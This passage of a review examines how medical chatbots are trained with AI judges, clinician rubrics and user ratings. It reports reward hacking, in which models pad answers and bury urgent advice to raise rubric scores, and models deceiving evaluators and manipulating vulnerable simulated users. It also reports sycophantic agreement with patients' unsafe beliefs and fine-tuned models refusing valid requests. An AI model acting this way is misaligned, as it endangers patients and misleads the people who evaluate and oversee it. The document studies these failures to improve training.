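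All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions, so the researchers could compare each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each AI judge with the majority of all ten. The table gives these results for some of the judges, and how often each abstained over the full set.

| Judge | Kappa with the physicians' majority | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual physicians | 0.709 | 2.7% on the easiest questions, 13.7% on the hardest (medians) |
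| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 6.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physician majority on 87.8% of answers, compared with 88.3% for the average physician. A good AI judge can therefore check short answers against a reference about as well as one additional physician. These figures don't show whether the remaining disagreements are scattered or concentrated on one topic.

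Combining several judges hardly helped. The researchers tested panels of three, five and seven judges, and the best, a panel of five, reached a kappa of 0.695. They selected and scored that panel on the same 200 questions, so even this tiny gain is probably overstated. Panels may have helped so little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes, or because the weaker members cancelled out any benefit.

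The study also found that four of the five models that had written answers marked their own as correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own as correct about 4 points less often. Judges also favoured answers from closely related models in five of six comparisons. This matters for training loops like Meditron's, in which the model was trained on its own verdicts, and for studies such as Savage and colleagues', in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and then graded the results.

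However, part of this apparent bias may be general leniency. A judge that scores all models generously will also score its own answers generously, and the analysis compared judges only on answers from themselves or related models. Subtracting each judge's leniency towards unrelated models would give a better estimate. Until someone does that, the safest course for a developer is to use a judge from a different family than the model being trained and check a sample of its labels against physicians' labels.

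The AI judges also differed from physicians in how readily they abstained. The instructions let both abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and physicians did so more often as questions got harder. The two AI judges that agreed most closely with physicians gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The two that abstained most were the least accurate, and their abstentions were only weakly related to question difficulty.

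A strong model may be accurate enough to judge every flashcard without abstaining, especially when it can see the reference answer. But Philipp and colleagues point out that when a model gives a wrong verdict instead of abstaining, nothing signals that a physician should see the case. A developer who wants to reserve doctors' time for doubtful cases would need another measure of doubt, such as disagreement between judges from different model families, and would have to test whether it identifies the judges' mistakes.

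## Experiments with scoring criteria written by clinicians

An AI judge can mark short answers about as well as a physician when it has a reference answer, but most patients' questions have no single right reply. For these, clinicians can write or correct a rubric for each question, and an AI judge checks the chatbot's answers against it throughout training. The judge can use the same rubric to mark any number of answers, so clinicians only have to work on each question once.

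Models trained this way have made large gains on benchmarks that use similar rubrics. It is less clear how much the clinicians contributed to these gains. In 2026, two research teams also found that a medical model can score higher while its answers get worse.

### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm him.

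One invented answer reads, in full, "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours." A second invented answer includes the patient's weight and blood results, applies the formula and recommends all 780 mEq, with no warning.

| Criterion | Points | Safe dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
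| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains what the base deficit means | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total, out of 22 | | 5 (23%) | 7 (32%) |

The dangerous answer scores higher, so if GRPO compared only these two answers, whose average is 27%, training would make the overdose more likely and the safe dose less likely. Raising the dose criterion from 5 points to 15 would reverse the order, giving the safe answer 47% and the overdose 22%, so the weights matter as much as the criteria.

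Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This did slightly better in their tests than adding up separate points, but it leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge, which makes the reward harder to inspect.

### HealthBench as a yardstick

Most of these experiments measure success with HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a Chinese medical model, HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, or about ten criteria per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following.

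In one question, a trainee obstetrician asks whether to raise a patient's insulin from 16 units to 20. The patient has diabetes in pregnancy, and her morning glucose is still too high. A good answer has to cover the dose, the danger of low blood sugar and the checks on the baby.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the official grading. Indirect evidence suggests that a strong model can do this job. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three newer models judged individual criteria and scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, about as high as human graders' agreement with one another on HealthBench.

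HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult questions. The consensus subset uses criteria that physicians agreed on for especially important behaviour, such as clearly stating an emergency referral.

When OpenAI released the benchmark, no model scored above 32% on the Hard subset, and many scored zero. By September 2025, GPT-5 had reached 46.2% and Baichuan-M2 34.7%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores no longer reflect what the best can do. Newer scores may not be comparable, because some developers now deduct points for long answers in their evaluations.

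### What doctors' revisions added in ClinAlign

Lyu and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on doctors' contribution. They first trained a small model to imitate 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics. The small model's score on the training questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it made no lasting progress on questions it had not seen, so they used rubrics as a reward instead.

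GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each of the 7,034 questions that physicians had relabelled. A physician then corrected each draft, and a second physician audited the result. They settled 75.3% of the rubrics in one round, while 9.3% took three. The project used 632 hours and roughly $15,000, but these totals include the relabelling, so the time and money spent on the revisions alone are unknown.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. A larger Qwen model judged eight answers to each question. The last three columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark.

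| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Reasoning | Safety and ethics | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 49.8 |
| AI drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 52.6 |
| Doctors' revisions | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.9 |
| General principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 52.6 |
| General principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 55.4 |

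On the Hard subset, scores rose 16.0 points with the AI-drafted criteria alone and 17.7 points with doctors' revisions. The 1.7-point difference could be due to chance, since the paper gives a single figure for each version and no margin of error. The revisions look more valuable on HealthBench as a whole, where they added 4.1 points.

On safety, by contrast, the AI drafts did better than the doctors' revisions, by 3.6 points. All seven safety scores reported for the trained and starting models fit a test of exactly 109 questions, so the gap would be only four answers. The paper's text describes reasoning as little changed, but its table shows a rise of 6.9 points with the doctors' revisions and none with the drafts. The reasoning test seems to be about as short, so that rise would be only about seven answers.

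The comparison also understates what doctors contributed, because GPT-5.1 wrote each "AI draft" using the physicians' choice between two answers. The experiment therefore measures only the value of correcting the criteria after doctors have chosen the better answer. Drafts based on the public's votes, or on no votes, would have shown the value of both the choice and the corrections.

The number of revised rubrics used in training is also unclear. Training usually stopped within 20 steps. If each step used 64 questions, as the stated batch size suggests, those runs covered at most 1,280 questions, under a fifth of the set. In a separate test, however, scores kept rising as the researchers increased the number of distinct questions from 1,000 to 20,000, which is hard to reconcile with such short runs.

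The 119 general principles may be the better use of doctors' time. Lyu and colleagues sorted them by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. The patient with chest tightness would fall under "conditionally emergent", meaning an important danger can't be ruled out without more details. Under the principle for such cases, a response should use calm language, give steps in order, and say clearly when and where to get emergency care.

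On the same 7,034 questions, models trained with rubrics built from these principles did about as well on HealthBench as those trained with rubrics that doctors had revised one by one. Adding 16,872 questions raised scores further on every test in the table. The researchers did not train a model on ordinary AI drafts for those extra questions, so the improvement may have come from the principles or simply from having more questions.

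All these results depend on AI graders. Lyu and colleagues compared their training judge with GPT-4.1 on 11,446 verdicts, and the two agreed on 87.6%. They did not report a check against physicians. Since GPT-4.1 also grades HealthBench, any feature of a response that both models overrate would raise both the training reward and the test score.

After training on doctors' medical rubrics, the model's score on a creative writing test rose from 13.2 to 55.3, which suggests that it learned something more general than medicine. Lyu and colleagues interpret the gain as better attention to what users want, but the model could equally have learned a style that AI graders score highly.

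### Criteria written by doctors or by AI models

Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' criteria with AI-written ones more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
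| AI-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written criteria, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |

The physicians' criteria did no better than criteria that an AI model wrote from a reference answer, even though the test used criteria like the physicians', which should have given them an advantage. Without the reference answer, the AI-written criteria did worse by 3.9 points. Expert knowledge therefore seems to help, but an expert may be able to supply it by writing one good answer and letting a model write the criteria. This could save time, although the study did not measure how long either task takes.

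In a separate comparison, removing the criteria that describe errors to avoid left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that AI models are poor at predicting which mistakes a chatbot will make. If so, clinicians could contribute a good deal to this part of the rubric. The test may also give errors too little weight for the difference to show.

*Baichuan-M2* describes how a company had clinicians choose scoring criteria from AI-written candidates and give each a weight from −10 to 10. A model trained on their choices then wrote new criteria while the medical model was being trained, including halfway through consultations with simulated patients. On 100 cases, its criteria matched the clinicians' 92.7% of the time. This measure is lenient because GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as a match if it judged that they addressed the same aspect of an answer.

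The team also found that a judge could misread negative criteria. When asked whether an answer "conformed" to a description of bad behaviour, the judge tended to assess whether the answer was good rather than whether the behaviour was present. Separate instructions for positive and negative criteria reduced the problem. Without such a fix, training might reward the behaviour a clinician had warned against.

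It is unclear how much clinicians contributed to Baichuan-M2's high scores, because the model was also trained on extra medical text and 2 million SFT examples, and went through two other stages of reinforcement learning.

### ProMedical's safety veto

When rubric scores are combined in a weighted sum, a dangerous answer can make up the lost points elsewhere. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, tried to prevent this by comparing answers on safety first. Their rubrics have three parts: basic proficiency, bonus qualities such as empathy, and safety violations. Between two answers, the one with fewer violations wins. Proficiency counts only if they tie on safety, and the bonus counts only if they tie on both safety and proficiency.

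For reinforcement learning, they turned this ranking into a number:

reward = (proficiency + a small bonus, capped at 1 + m) − λ × number of violations

The penalty λ must be at least 1 + m. With m = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, an otherwise perfect answer with one violation gets 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, while a safe answer that meets no other criterion gets zero. This stops a chatbot from trading safety for detail, but the safety criteria must be worded carefully, because the chatbot learns to prefer an empty reply if a criterion forbids something useful.

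The paper's examples show that risk. In one, a relative of a cancer patient began, "If you are a doctor". The AI-drafted rubric vetoed a good reply because the chatbot admitted it was an AI. Physicians removed this rule and kept the requirement for a professional tone. In another example, a reply was vetoed for stating that raised pancreatic enzymes "confirm" pancreatitis in a woman with severe abdominal pain and vomiting, but doctors often make the diagnosis from typical pain and clearly raised enzymes. So a violation in this system sometimes concerns how an AI should present itself and involves no obvious danger to the patient.

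Ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years' practice, judged the 795 cases in the project's test set. They worked independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The physicians spent about 30 minutes on each judgement and earned $4 for it, or $8 an hour, a third of the rate in ClinAlign. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.88, far above the 0.47 for ClinAlign's choices between answers. Detailed criteria probably explain much of the difference, because the physicians did not have to decide for themselves what mattered most.

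For the training data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 applied them. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500 and fed the corrections back as examples.

Geng and colleagues report that a model trained this way beat one trained on ordinary preferences from *UltraMedical*, on both HealthBench and their own test. The criteria also brought modest but useful gains in reward model accuracy. A reward model trained on *UltraMedical*'s original labels chose the better answer 80.5% of the time. Relabelling the pairs with ProMedical's criteria raised this to 81.9%, and training on each criterion separately raised it to 83.6%.

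They then tested three training algorithms with the same rubric-based signal.

| Method | Proficiency | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.40 | 85.10 | 72.05 |
| PPO | 88.10 | 87.40 | 74.20 |
| GRPO, one blended score | 91.20 | 81.50 | 73.15 |
| GRPO, separate safety veto | 90.85 | 90.26 | 76.39 |

According to the reported scores, the veto raised safety by almost 9 points and barely lowered proficiency. These scores should be treated with caution, however, because the proficiency, safety and bonus scores given here for the trained chatbot are identical, to two decimal places, to those the paper gives elsewhere for its reward model. These should be separate measurements, since the chatbot writes answers and the reward model judges them. The figure of 90.26 also appears in the main results as the reward model's accuracy on proficiency, while its accuracy on safety there is 87.39.

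The same doubt applies to the headline gains. ProMedical reports in its abstract that reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-8B by 22.3 points overall and 21.7 on safety. These figures match, to within rounding, the gaps between the reward model and the untrained Qwen3-8B when both acted as judges. ProMedical is therefore better evidence that separate safety criteria help a model recognise unsafe answers than that they help it write safe ones.

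### Higher scores and worse answers

The main objection to rubric training is that a chatbot can learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers. Most criteria reward an answer for containing something, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. If the benchmark uses similar criteria, padding will also raise the benchmark score and look like progress.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest medical evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench: the standard set, which is specific to each conversation, and the consensus set, which measures whether the answer gets the important decision right.

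| Reward used in training | Standard criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The standard score rose by 5.5 points while the consensus score fell by more than half. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. In one answer to a patient with chest tightness, the instruction to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters, about a page of text, and she might stop reading before she reached it. When the model was told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria.

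AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model. One chose it in 66% of pairs and another in 94%.

The researchers traced the problem to the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item from the checklist, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A chatbot could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and earn a higher reward, as the answer with the overdose did in the bicarbonate example.

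*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar reversal with a different model. Strong AI judges preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the same kinds of judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't use it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

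About 90% of the weight in those rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors it should avoid. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer can mislead.

A weak judge adds to the problem by crediting answers for criteria they don't meet. The study trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. By the end of training, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was to pass an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, a reply that warned of heart problems but never mentioned an ambulance could get full marks for a criterion that required both.

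Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in their main tests, so some of the improvement they measured may be of this kind.

### How far the objection reaches

Both studies of gaming used rubrics written by AI models, so they do not show that physicians' criteria would fail in the same way. Physicians might remove criteria that are too easy to meet, or add penalties for burying urgent advice. Lyu and colleagues believe that their physicians' edits reduced gaming, though they did not measure this effect separately. Their model also improved on a safety test from outside HealthBench, which suggests that it learned more than the patterns HealthBench rewards.

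Short training may also have protected ClinAlign, whose runs usually stopped within 20 steps. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the consensus score in a repeat of the experiment fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end.

The comparison also favors the untrained model, which did well on the consensus criteria by giving short, conservative answers that left out much of what the other criteria required. AI models did most of the grading in both studies, and they may penalize long answers more than patients would.

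Developers have tried several remedies. *Baichuan-M2* adds a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, so a 400-token answer gets 0.2 and a 1,600-token answer gets 0.1. The bonus applies only when the group's rubric scores are high enough, and only to answers that rank well within the group. It shortened answers while the HealthBench score kept rising. But shortening answers is not enough by itself. In the table above, the shorter answers did almost as badly on the consensus criteria because the reward still favored the wrong content.

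*ConRub-Med* (2026) deducts credit for incorrect content instead of just withholding it. This produced a lower training reward than yes-or-no scoring (about 0.75 against 0.79), but a higher average on medical tests (51.5 against 49.3) and shorter answers. Padding evidently accounted for part of the higher training reward under yes-or-no scoring.

Grouping the criteria changes the weighted sum itself, because an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the bicarbonate rubric, one group could contain the safe dose, the reason for it and the warning. An answer that recommended the overdose would then earn nothing from that group, but it could still earn points from a group about the calculation, because the group scores are added together. That may be why grouping recovered only part of the loss.

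In medicine, having the judge give one score for the whole list worked as well as the more elaborate rewritten groups. Penalizing drift from the reference model restored the consensus score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning, much as Gao and colleagues found with ordinary reward models.

No remedy brought the consensus score back to the untrained model's 54.1. SFT on the example answers that came with the same rubric collection raised the score to 66.3, so the training questions did not cause the drop.

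A developer can check for this failure by keeping some of the physicians' criteria out of training and reporting the score on them separately. *Baichuan-M2* reports a consensus score comparable with those of leading commercial models at the time, but not the score from before rubric training. ClinAlign's main results include HealthBench's overall and Hard scores but not the consensus score, so they cannot show whether its model became worse at putting urgent advice where a patient will see it.

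## Training on users' approval, and what chatbots in use have shown

A rubric gives a judge some of an expert's knowledge, but users rate a chatbot's replies without one, and many asked their question because they did not know the answer. Lay people have trusted inaccurate medical replies nearly as much as accurate ones. In theory, training on users' ratings can reverse a chatbot's answer if most raters share a misconception. Researchers have looked for this problem in trained models, and OpenAI has described how users' ratings contributed to a faulty version of ChatGPT.

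### Raters who cannot check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem, which used two non-medical tasks. In one, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers trained both models with PPO and paid people to judge their output from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. For the coding task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

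For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
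|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the judges' acceptance rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first setting, the judges were less accurate than random guessing. Some of the trained model's arguments included invented statistics. Some of its programs were so hard to follow that people gave up reading the code and relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed.

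Faults in the set-up may explain much of this. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by other researchers, reviewed the code and found that the reward models never saw the texts that the questions were about. The model being trained saw only the opening of each text, which, by GPT-4o's estimate, left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore reward a persuasive argument but not, in most cases, a correct one.

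The critics re-ran the Chatbot Arena setting with full texts, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something else in the set-up. They did not repeat the human judging or re-run the other two settings. According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often lack full information too.

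The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Neither version of the experiment tests the main worry in medicine either, which is that the model has information its rater lacks. The original experiment withheld the relevant information from both the model and the reward model, and the re-run gave it to both. A medical chatbot may well have learned that sumatriptan can narrow the coronary arteries when the person rating it does not know this.

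An experiment by Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, is closer to that case. They used reinforcement learning to train models on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who looked at average ratings or a few sample conversations could easily miss this. Real patients might respond differently from simulated users, but Carroll, who also advised the critics of Wen and colleagues, accepts that training on users' ratings creates an incentive to manipulate or deceive them.

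### Chatbots that give way to patients

Medical researchers have mostly tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with requests that make no sense, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a model that complied was contradicting information it could give correctly.

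GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 70B refused the most, but only 21. The researchers then told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason 94% of the time, while GPT-4o mini refused 62% of the time. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, began to refuse most requests but usually could not explain what was wrong with them.

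Fine-tuning worked even without hints. Chen and colleagues used SFT to train two of the models on 300 illogical requests with clear refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs that had not appeared in training. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. The fine-tuned versions complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests, though the researchers conclude that the models did not become overcautious. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious problem for patients.

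A single request is also an easy test, because real patients can keep arguing. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) scripted 600 conversations in which a patient holds on to an unsafe belief through five messages. A physician checked the safe position for every case. The table gives the results across 20 model configurations and four kinds of prompt.

| Patient's message | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
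|---|---|
| Opening question | 5.9% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 58.5% |
| Friends or family agree | 39.0% |
| An article, video or post supports it | 73.4% |
| Direct demand for agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave safe advice at first, so an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark would have missed most of these failures. The lower figure for the third message mainly reflects vague replies. Telling the models not to be sycophantic cut unsafe agreement over the whole conversation from 58.0% to 43.9%. Models gave in most often when patients played down symptoms that needed care, as the woman with chest tightness might by insisting that it passed last time.

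These rates are somewhat uncertain. The patient's messages were fixed in advance and did not change in response to the model's replies. Qwen3-32B graded every reply and was also one of the models under test. Two people agreed well with its grades, but they checked only conversations with MedGemma-27B.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including newer commercial ones, on 1,391 cases described in the patient's own words. In each conversation, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease,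 the rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 50.0% for the older Gemma 3 27B.

GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to one the patient had not suggested. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were hard enough that a model's first diagnosis could be wrong.

In both studies, MedGemma was less sycophantic than Gemma, which shares its base model. It agreed with unsafe beliefs in 47.6% of replies in MedPRESS, against 61.4% for Gemma, and adopted invented diseases in 26.2% of conversations, against 50.0%. Medical training seems to reduce sycophancy, but the comparison covers all of that training at once, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

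### Whether preference training is the cause

Tests on finished models cannot identify the stage of training that made them sycophantic. There is a good theoretical reason to suspect preference training, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive from the usual RLHF optimum. Divide the possible replies to a patient's false belief into those that endorse it and those that correct it. At the optimum, with β again setting the strength of the drift penalty,

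new odds of endorsing = old odds × E / C

where E is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's endorsing replies and C is the same average over its correcting replies. Training makes the model more sycophantic whenever E is larger than C.

To see how often rewards favour endorsement, the researchers had public reward models score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each of many general-knowledge questions. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

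Shapira and colleagues argue that a model confident in its knowledge is almost immune to learning to endorse a false belief, because it rarely endorses the belief before training. This holds only if the reward gap favoring endorsement is modest. If 70% of raters prefer endorsement, training at β = 0.1 on a reward that matches their choices would raise a model's endorsement rate from 1% to 98%.

Their remedy is to subtract β × log(E/C) from the reward of every endorsing reply, which leaves the odds unchanged. But the developer must first know which of the users' beliefs are false, and in medicine that takes the expert knowledge that the raters lacked.

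Measurements taken during training suggest that preference training is only part of the cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each training stage, using three sycophancy tests, one of which included medical questions. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Some of the SFT data came from larger models that had undergone preference training, so preferences may still have influenced the scores indirectly.

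Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B, one of the same three models. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

They then altered the DPO data to find the reason. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. Training only on answers from these two models gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, gave 0.6%. Only the labels changed, so this is strong evidence that DPO can cause or remove sycophancy.

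The cause was also very hard to see in the data. Of about 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those contained a sycophantic answer. But the large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in under pressure, and OLMo seems to have picked up this tendency from subtle differences between the two models' answers. SFT on only the preferred answers produced less than half the increase.

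A medical developer who pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, as the PediatricsGPT team did, could pass on sycophancy in the same way. Not all DPO data has this effect. The official DPO stage of another open model, Tülu 3, slightly lowered the rate of sycophancy. Its paired answers came from a mixture of models, and a GPT judge chose between them.

The two studies of OLMo 3 probably disagree because they applied different kinds of pressure. In the study by Blank and colleagues, the user only objected. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to reasons and citations. The SFT model already gave way to these about 60% of the time, which left less room for an increase.

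Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found that sycophancy depends on the type of pressure. They tested 13 versions of models from five families. Even models with only pretraining deferred to a claim in the question, and more so if it came from a professor. These models mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training gave way more often. That further training includes SFT, so the result does not isolate the effect of preference training.

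Training a model to sound soothing can make the problem worse, whichever stage causes it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable (2025)* reports that warmer models made more errors, especially when the user stated a belief. This is a concern for projects that prefer comforting rewrites to doctors' original replies.

### ChatGPT's reward from users' ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training in more detail.

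OpenAI trains its updates with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

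An invented example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a correct reply 1.0 and an agreeable but wrong one 0.4, while the users' signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. The reference model gives both replies equally often, and β is 0.1. Training on the main signal alone makes the correct reply 99.8% likely. Adding the users' signal at half weight lowers this to 92%, and adding it at full weight lowers it to 27%.

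The people who gave these ratings had also asked the questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this strengthens the bias, because someone with a misconception may reward replies that share it. The same reasoning would apply to a patient who hopes to hear that her chest tightness is harmless.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward, so it was likely to favour a model trained to earn them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

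Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to that process. It also promised to block releases over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an early trial that users could opt into and said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

This is unusually direct evidence from a product that 500 million people used each week, by OpenAI's count. But it is the company's early assessment, not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part.

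### Health chatbots in use

OpenAI has involved physicians in testing its models' health answers, most visibly through HealthBench. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also lists health among the high-stakes subjects it tests before release. Physicians' role in training is less clear. In the same account, OpenAI mentions example answers by "humans or existing models" but does not identify any of the writers or raters as physicians. Physician-written tests can reveal faults in a chatbot, but the chatbot changes only if the developer acts on the results.

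Google has gone further in testing a health chatbot with patients under supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before an urgent care appointment. One hundred patients completed the conversation, and the analysis covers the 98 who then attended their appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No conversation had to be stopped.

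This result is encouraging, but zero stops in 100 conversations is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the woman with chest tightness might never have reached AMIE. The supervisor did add something in three cases, including once to rule out a possible emergency and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care.

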